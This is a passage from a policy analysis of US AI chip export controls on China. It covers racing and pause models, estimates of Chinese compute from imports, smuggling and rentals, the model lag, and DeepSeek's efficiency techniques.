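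Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. They model two firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

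Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. In the simplest version, the risk is constant once a firm is past the safety line. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last, and if it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is between the limits, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research favors pacing because a firm gives up less by waiting for it.

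They then suppose that a firm's newest models stay hidden until it deploys them. With g at 0.5 and a delay of six months, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. When the risk is between the two limits, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is above the upper limit, pacing holds however long the delay is, because running ahead is too dangerous to be worth it.

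These findings conflict less than they seem to, because information about rivals plays a different role in each model. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so learning that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching and adjusting. Each can hold back on the condition that the other does, and they can enforce that condition because they see each other's progress. If the controls push Chinese developers into secrecy, that might slightly reduce the danger in a race that nobody is trying to stop, but it would make any agreement to slow down more fragile. Armstrong and his colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

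Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had studied trust directly in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, racing forever becomes self-sustaining and disaster is certain. They then add doubt about whether the rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

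Better monitoring doesn't always help when trust is intermediate. A firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops has a reason to let the rival stop first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster detection removes this problem. A policy that convinced either Beijing or Washington that the other will never slow down would move the two countries toward the low-trust case.

### What a gap in compute does to a pause agreement

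*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modeling chip controls. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind might agree to pause. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's methods, which initially supplies 81 percent of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

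Gan models hardware restrictions as slower research by the follower. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection of the leader's methods, lengthens it to 14.9 months. If the leader spends all the available time on a pause, either hardware restriction lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 29 percent to 24 percent, and halving diffusion lowers it to 18 percent. Part of the difference comes from the size of the cuts, since a 10 percent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. Even so, export controls would extend the US lead much less if China could still copy American methods.

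A compute gap also helps a mutual pause last. Both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later catches up faster, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's main example, an agreement can hold until about month 19. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and with the same monitoring cost the agreement could not start. Export controls could therefore give the United States time to catch cheating, an argument their supporters seldom make.

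In the same model, a wide lead makes cheating slower but also more attractive, much as it does for the laggard in Roussel's model. The follower gains less from cooperating when it is far behind. Gan at first assumes that an open race would give the two countries equal shares of control. If the leader would instead get 55 percent, the agreement can hold only until about month 11, and at 60 percent only until month 3.

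How the leader uses its time matters too. Suppose it passes a domestic rule that caps the risk from its own AI each month. The rule cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if the leader is considered alone, but raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent when the follower is racing. The cap slows the leader late in the race, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up. A rule that fixes research at 5 percent of compute and safety at 25 percent throughout lowers the global chance to 41 percent. So even if a lead persuaded Congress to regulate, as Amodei hopes, a badly designed law could waste the lead.

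### What the models leave out

None of these modelers treats the controls as a choice to which the other country responds. Δ and e are fixed numbers in Armstrong's model, so the table above relies on assumptions about how the controls would change them. Gan assumes that hardware restrictions always work and have no downside. A realistic model would let the leader decide how much to restrict, let the laggard smuggle chips, build its own or retaliate, and make enmity depend on the leader's actions. Without these features, a model can show that controls might backfire but can't show how likely that is.

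Roussel and colleagues also leave out domestic politics by treating each country as a single rational actor. They list this among their limitations, noting that American parties are also trying to win the next election. A unified American government would probably not have reversed itself on the H20 so quickly. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both countries know how far apart they are in the race, and suspect that more uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain.

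The parameters are mostly guesses. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control. Analysts can estimate the lead from chip counts and model release dates, but they can judge enmity only from speeches, canceled talks and retaliation. In the formula Δ/e, a 20 percent error in enmity matters about as much as a 20 percent error in the lead.

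## How much computing power have the controls denied China?

Estimates of the lead, the Δ in Armstrong's formula, depend partly on chip counts with wide margins of error. According to 2026 estimates, Chinese companies can use the equivalent of 3 to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and American companies several times more. On most measures, the best Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. Nobody can observe how much more compute China would have without the controls.

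### China's compute by source

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and does arithmetic at the same speed. A chip's rating is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, so a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an H20 as 0.15. The rating doesn't include memory, so it undervalues the H20.

The most detailed public count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026), covers chips inside China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

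| Source | H100-equivalents | Share | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Only about 63,000 of the legal imports date from before October 2022. Nvidia and AMD sold China the other 400,000 or so while the controls were in force, mostly as chips they had designed to stay within the limits. The table excludes pending H200 orders. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that an H200 is almost six times as powerful as an H20, so fewer than half a million H200s would double China's legal stock.

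A colleague at ChinaTalk instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at 2.8 million, though he calls his method less precise. A third estimate comes from a Chinese official's speech, which one of ChinaTalk's readers pointed out. The speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. Official totals are hard to use, though, because countries count differently. A national figure that China's industry ministry released in April 2026 was more than 6,000 times what the Top500 ranking of supercomputers implies, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

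In October 2026, IFP published a higher estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year and 8.8 million by the end of 2027. 정 (2026) reported in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* that about 24 percent of the 2026 total is rented abroad and 22 percent is smuggled. IFP forecast that nearly a third of the total at the end of 2027 would come from overseas rental and 7 percent from smuggling (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026).

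IFP forecast that rented computing power would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its smuggling figures are odd because they imply a fall from about 1 million (22 percent of 4.6 million) to about 600,000 (7 percent of 8.8 million), and a stock of smuggled chips shouldn't shrink by 40 percent in a year. Perhaps the 7 percent covers only newly smuggled chips. IFP, which wants tighter controls, made the forecast before the November rule on rentals, so it describes what Chinese companies stood to get under the old rules.

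### How analysts estimate smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the number of diverted chips in two ways. The first method adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 280,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations and scales up the result, assuming that only about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each seems to sell. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

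Estimates of chip smuggling depend heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the known smuggled chips, so a single new case can change the total a lot. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after one indictment. The two groups' estimates are fairly close, but both borrowed from an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

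The SemiAnalysis estimate is higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is about a million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s, and closer to two million if they were Blackwells. Nanos and colleagues support the estimate with a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times those Taiwan reports exporting to China.

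Legitimate trade could explain most of that ratio, because ordinary servers also pass through third countries and fall under the same customs category. Nanos and colleagues therefore divide the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units. The result is $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which is the price of a machine with eight top AI chips. They estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

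The customs data are good evidence that many AI servers reach China through other countries, but they account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys about 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, which would draw roughly a third of a gigawatt. The rest of the figure must come from earlier years, from other routes (SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest), and from private sources that outsiders can't check. Customs data also can't show whether a server was smuggled or licensed. SemiAnalysis calls the public statistics "infallible", although it concedes that import and export records never match exactly. It also sells subscriptions to the data behind its charts and recommends them in the same article, so it profits if readers think the public record misses a lot.

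Epoch AI ran a similar check on one smuggling route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). At the prices in the largest American indictment, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling, which is plausible for one route among several. Overall, the evidence fits a smuggled total of between half a million and two million H100-equivalents, and even the low end is about as much as China has imported legally.

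### Rented compute

Estimates of rented compute are even less precise. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, which is so wide because cloud companies publish no figures. ChinaTalk asked the four big American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The US government apparently lacked figures too. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began mapping these rentals only in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

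Analysts also disagree about whether Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts it, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But people in the data center business told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many Chinese companies train their models abroad and run them at home. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, which carries the Caijing report, adds that a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. Caijing's sources are more convincing, because chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building during training, so it matters little how far away the engineers are.

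If so, rented compute matters more to Chinese developers than its share of the total suggests, because it comes in large clusters of new chips, and China has few of those at home. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

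### How much more the United States has

Estimates of the US lead over China in AI computing power range from about fourfold to sixteenfold, largely because analysts compare different things. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's estimate that chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The Star relays estimates that the United States holds 50 to 75 percent of the world's AI compute, which would be 10 to 15 million of those H100-equivalents, or roughly four to five times China's 2.8 million. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, compares the chips installed in the United States with all those Chinese companies can use, including rentals, and puts the ratio at about six. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the sixteenfold figure comes from IFP and covers only compute for training.

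Where chips are located is a poor guide to who uses them. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but Chinese companies can rent some of that compute. Chips can also sit idle. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned companies bought them and ran them badly. If the true share is even half that, China has lacked good clusters more than it has lacked chips.

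### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of the lag between open-weight and closed models. For the leading models whose weights anyone can download, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

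Averages avoid this problem. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Both figures are stand-ins for the gap between China and the United States. They work reasonably well while the best open models are Chinese, but they miss any stronger models that Chinese companies keep closed. IFP compares the two countries directly and puts China 6.5 months behind.

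The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and an old benchmark stops separating the best models once they all do well on it. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. These measurements all cover only released models, and American companies may reach a given score privately well before they release anything.

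### Why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap

Suppose again that capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, and that Chinese developers know the same methods as American ones but have k times less compute. If that product grows by a factor of G each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

ln k / ln G years.

Amodei guessed that efficiency improves fourfold a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that AI's demand for compute doubles every 6 to 10 months, which at the midpoint is nearly threefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a G of about 11. At that rate, a sixfold gap in compute means a lag of nine months, and a sixteenfold gap means 14 months. A lag of four months corresponds to a compute gap of only 2.2 times.

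Chinese models are closer to American models than one would expect from the chip counts, partly because no company trains a model on a whole country's chips. Several American companies divide the American stock and use much of it to serve customers. A Chinese company that rents one large cluster and uses most of it for training can get much closer to an American rival than the national totals suggest.

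Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This saves much of the work of discovering how to produce those outputs. IFP considers distillation a key reason that the lag is so short, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale. China rejects such accusations. Distillation helps a follower stay close but does little to help it overtake the leader, so the lag could stay short for years without China taking the lead.

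Public benchmarks may also understate how far Chinese models trail US ones. On private tests, the lag is eight to ten months, about what a sixfold compute gap would predict, but the inputs are so rough that the match may be a coincidence.

A chip shortage can also hurt in ways that benchmark scores don't capture. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model after releasing it in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, concludes that chip limits have shaped Chinese models more than stopped them, by pushing companies toward smaller and more efficient designs.

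Factors other than chip supply also affect how far a model trails the frontier. In Raschka's data, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though export controls do not limit Amazon's supply of chips.

### What China would have had without the controls

The computing power the controls have denied China is the difference between the stock it would have without them and the stock it has now. The simplest way to estimate this is to guess what share of the world's chips Chinese companies would have bought. With 15 percent of Epoch AI's 20 million, they would have 3 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's count. With 25 percent they would have 5 million, and the controls would have denied them nearly half. Allen's argument implies that the extra chips would have come largely from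 American buyers. If the United States has 12 million now, moving 2.2 million to China would reduce the American advantage from more than four times China's stock to about twice. Nobody knows the actual share, and it can't be worked out from Huang's claim that Nvidia once had 95 percent of the Chinese market, because that figure doesn't show how much of Nvidia's output China would have bought.

Another approach is to compare the chips themselves. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the controls created a 23.6-fold performance gap between the best Nvidia chips and unrestricted ones, and that the policy change on chips like the H200 could shrink it to 3.54-fold. This gap is a good measure of how strict the rules are on paper, but it overstates how much computing power China has been denied in practice, because Chinese companies can buy more of the weaker chips, and because smuggled and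 rented chips are often Nvidia's best.

AI Frontiers estimates the largest effect, based on a historical argument. It argues that without American pressure on the Dutch government, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more later, and could by now have been second only to TSMC in advanced chips. On this view, China's main loss is the industry it could have built, most of which is left out when counting only missing Nvidia chips. But the EUV ban predates the October 2022 rules, and the argument assumes that SMIC would have mastered machines that Intel and Samsung have struggled to use as well as TSMC does. AI Frontiers also concluded in mid-2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

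Rhodium Group projects the US advantage over China in computing power under two policies. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent American compute through big American cloud providers, and the US advantage peaks at seven times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to five times if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and to three times if it grows fast. In the stricter scenario, the United States stops unlicensed rentals, smuggling and H200 sales, and its advantage rises from six times to twelve in 2027. By 2030 it is seventeen times if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and five times if it grows fast.

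Strict controls therefore widen the gap greatly in 2027, whatever Chinese chipmakers do. By 2030, the result depends on whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. If strict controls lead to fast growth and loose ones to slow growth, as Huang argues, the American advantage is fivefold either way. If the controls have no effect on Chinese chipmaking, strict controls widen the gap whether it grows quickly or slowly.

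The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence than any of these comparisons, because it could suddenly cut off one source of compute and would affect some companies more than others. Moonshot expects that losing overseas compute would stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year, 정 reports. If Moonshot slows down that much while Chinese companies that rent less keep their pace, the difference would be a fairly direct measure of how much losing compute slows a developer. Distillation could still blur the result, as could a license that lets Moonshot keep renting.

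## What did DeepSeek's 2025 releases show about scarcity and efficiency?

Moonshot's reliance on rented chips suggests that Chinese developers still need American hardware. The best-known evidence that they can manage with little of it comes from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, in January 2025. Both were open-weight, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to work more efficiently.

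### What the models cost

DeepSeek multiplied the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives the figures for V3. DeepSeek disclosed the R1 figures later in 2025, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), around the time Nature published the work as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

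| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining (learning to predict text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training (turning the result into an assistant) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
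| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for the equivalent of 57 days. R1 cost so little to train because DeepSeek started from V3 and needed only 512 H800s, for roughly 200 hours on R1-Zero and then about 80 hours on R1.

The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the cost of serving users. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a full year at the same price would cost $36 million, which gives a better idea of what a company needs to experiment before a big run. R1's total omits trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

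Many people compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure with the entire budgets of American companies. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports, for example, that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. That total covers all of Anthropic's computing that year, so we can't use it to measure how much more efficient DeepSeek was.

The models were good. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V3 scored 59 percent, between OpenAI's GPT-4o (50) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (65). R1 scored 71.5 percent, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

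### How DeepSeek got more out of each chip

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). In most layers, a small router sends each token to 8 of 256 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size that used every parameter would have needed 18 times as many.

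The savings require extra communication between chips. Together, the experts are too big for one chip, so DeepSeek spread them over eight servers with eight chips each, and each token's data has to be sent to its experts and back. Data moves at 160 gigabytes a second between chips in the same server, but at only 50 between servers. DeepSeek found that its chips would spend about as much time communicating as computing.

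One remedy was to limit how often a token crosses the slow network:

1. The router may choose experts on at most four servers, so a token makes at most four crossings.
2. On each of those servers, the token goes first to the chip in the same position as the one that sent it.
3. That chip forwards the token over the faster internal links to the neighbors that hold the chosen experts.

The forwarding happens while other tokens are crossing between servers, so it takes almost no extra time. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could have used 13 experts per token instead of 8 with the same communication overhead.

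The other remedy, DualPipe, keeps chips working during the remaining waiting time. Engineers usually divide a model's layers among groups of chips and pass batches of text through them like cars on an assembly line. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends at once, so a chip can compute on one batch while the data for another is in transit. This requires two copies of the parameters, but if chips would otherwise wait half the time, keeping them busy throughout nearly doubles their output.

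DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, and a single very large value can force the small ones down to zero, so DeepSeek gave each small group of values its own scale. It also found that the H800 rounds too heavily when it adds up many 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. It fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of that of 16-bit training.

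For R1, the saving came from how DeepSeek graded answers. Its method, group relative policy optimization, has the model write 16 answers to the same question, and simple rules check whether each is correct. The score for an answer with reward r is

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to produce the right ones. The usual alternative trains a second model to estimate how good an answer is, which takes more memory and compute. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

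Few of these techniques respond directly to the export controls. Nvidia had cut the H800's links within a server to less than half the speed of the H100's, but it did not slow the chip's arithmetic, and the network between servers was no slower than in a typical H100 cluster. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and R1's grading method would save as much on unrestricted chips. DeepSeek's clearest adaptation to the H800 was to avoid tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each multiplication and exchange results at every layer. Those exchanges take a long time over slow links, and DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to do without tensor parallelism.

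### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

Scarcity may encourage efficient designs like that of DeepSeek's V3, but companies without a chip shortage adopt them too. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Mistral, a French company that could buy any chip it wanted, released models of this kind a year before V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B offers some support for the view that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek, and the model it released five months before V3 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. It took about 11 times as many operations to train as V3, which is the better model. But Meta chose the simpler design partly because it is easier to train reliably.

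There is also broader evidence that Chinese researchers shifted toward efficiency. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently, and adapting them by retraining only a few parameters. They describe this as an association. ChatGPT, released less than two months after the October 2022 rule, also gave researchers everywhere a reason to look for more efficient ways to run language models. American companies also began to publish less about their methods, which could make the Chinese share of published efficiency research look larger.

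Amodei argued at the time that V3 was on the existing trend of falling costs, and rough arithmetic supports him. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and OpenAI released it 21 months before V3. On that trend, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, or a little under 2 × 10^24 if the yearly improvement is fourfold, as Amodei guessed. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 and was better than GPT-4, which puts it on the trend or somewhat ahead of it, depending on how much one values the extra quality.

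The biggest problem with the claim that V3 beat the controls is that DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China legally until October 2023. DeepSeek's papers don't give purchase dates, but if it bought the chips through ordinary channels, it got them before then. V3 therefore shows what a Chinese company could do under the October 2022 rule, but is little evidence of what one could do under the stricter rule that followed. Training V3 took 57 days on 2,048 H800s and would have taken more than a year on the same number of H20s, which are much slower.

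DeepSeek may not have been especially short of chips either. In January 2025, Amodei relayed a report that the company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had.

Liang Wenfeng has nevertheless repeatedly called access to chips his greatest challenge, according to AI Frontiers. He said this while his products were doing well, which makes it less likely that he was exaggerating the shortage to excuse a weak product. Others in the industry shared his concern. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive. The shortage continued after the efficiency gains. Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026) that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

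Chip scarcity probably influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, especially how they moved data between chips. There is much less evidence that it made DeepSeek improve faster than it would have with more chips. American companies keep their training methods secret, so outsiders can't tell which of DeepSeek's efficiency gains those companies had already found.

### How much compute does a new idea take?

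If new methods take little compute to discover, export controls can't do much to slow their discovery. To test this, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap.

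About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the number of operations needed to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100s. Nine took hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and didn't require training a model. Barnett inferred that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already.

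DeepSeek drew most of these ideas from research published by others, which remains available to a country short of chips. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett cataloged for V3, 5 came from DeepSeek, and he suspects even that share is inflated because developers tend to cite their own work.

The study's main limitation is that it counts only the experiments in successful papers, so it misses failed ideas and often the later tests of whether a method still works in a large model. DeepSeek's test of 8-bit arithmetic shows how much compute those later tests can require. Before using the method for V3, DeepSeek used it to train a model similar to its earlier V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token, on about a trillion tokens. That took roughly 1.3 × 10^23 operations, more than 50 times what GPT-2 took, and DeepSeek also needed a 16-bit run for comparison. Barnett's list also treats all innovations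 as equally valuable and leaves out post-training, where R1's advances were.

The computation needed to develop a typical innovation is rising too. It grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies have that much hardware, but not enough to test as many ideas at once as their American rivals, and they need many of the same chips to serve customers.

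People at Anthropic have emphasized this need for compute, though they also credit algorithms with most of the recent progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On the same day, December 4, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The largest models may have used more. Anthropic lobbies for tighter export controls, so it has a reason to stress how much compute matters, but its spending is consistent with that claim. You found that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, after fourfold growth each year, though that total includes serving customers as well as research.

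At the speed V3's chips achieved, 20,000 H800s could perform 10^26 operations in five and a half months. A large Chinese company could manage that, so a chip shortage probably limits the final training run less than it limits experiments and serving users.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a formula, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, for how much research suffers:

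speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With the same labor and a sixth of the research compute, a company would progress 45 percent as fast, and it would need more than four times the labor to keep up. The exponents are guesses, and a follower that can copy published methods will do better. Still, the formula shows how Barnett and Kaplan can both be right. A single good idea may take little compute to test, but a company with more chips can try more ideas and find the good ones sooner. Barnett's catalog supports the claim that China can keep innovating under export controls, but it doesn't show that China can innovate as fast as the United States.

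### Why efficiency gains also help the side with more chips

Suppose one country has six million AI chips and another has one million. Engineers in the second country discover how to get three times as much out of each chip and publish the method. The first country can now do what 18 million chips did before, and the second what 3 million did, so the ratio is still six to one.

DeepSeek's published V3 report describes the model's routing, DualPipe and 8-bit arithmetic in enough detail for competitors to copy them. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) said R1 had been "quite influential".

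Some innovations even widen the gap, because they help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts might save only 10 percent or so in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would then gain less from the technique than one with many.

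*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides a hint of this. Patel and Han trained small models, with up to 10^19 operations, using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. The combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold trend that Barnett cites, but the two estimates rest on different tests, so the difference may have other causes. The large contribution of data also matters for export controls, because a chip shortage doesn't stop anyone from downloading a better public text collection.

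Efficiency gains are more useful to the side with fewer chips when it is trying to reach a fixed level of capability than when it is trying to catch up. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take 10^25 in about two years. If some level of AI is dangerous in itself, for instance because it can help design weapons, export controls can delay China in reaching that level but can't prevent it for long. They have a better chance of preserving a US lead, since the US also keeps improving its models and benefits from the same methods.

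### What DeepSeek and Moonshot did next

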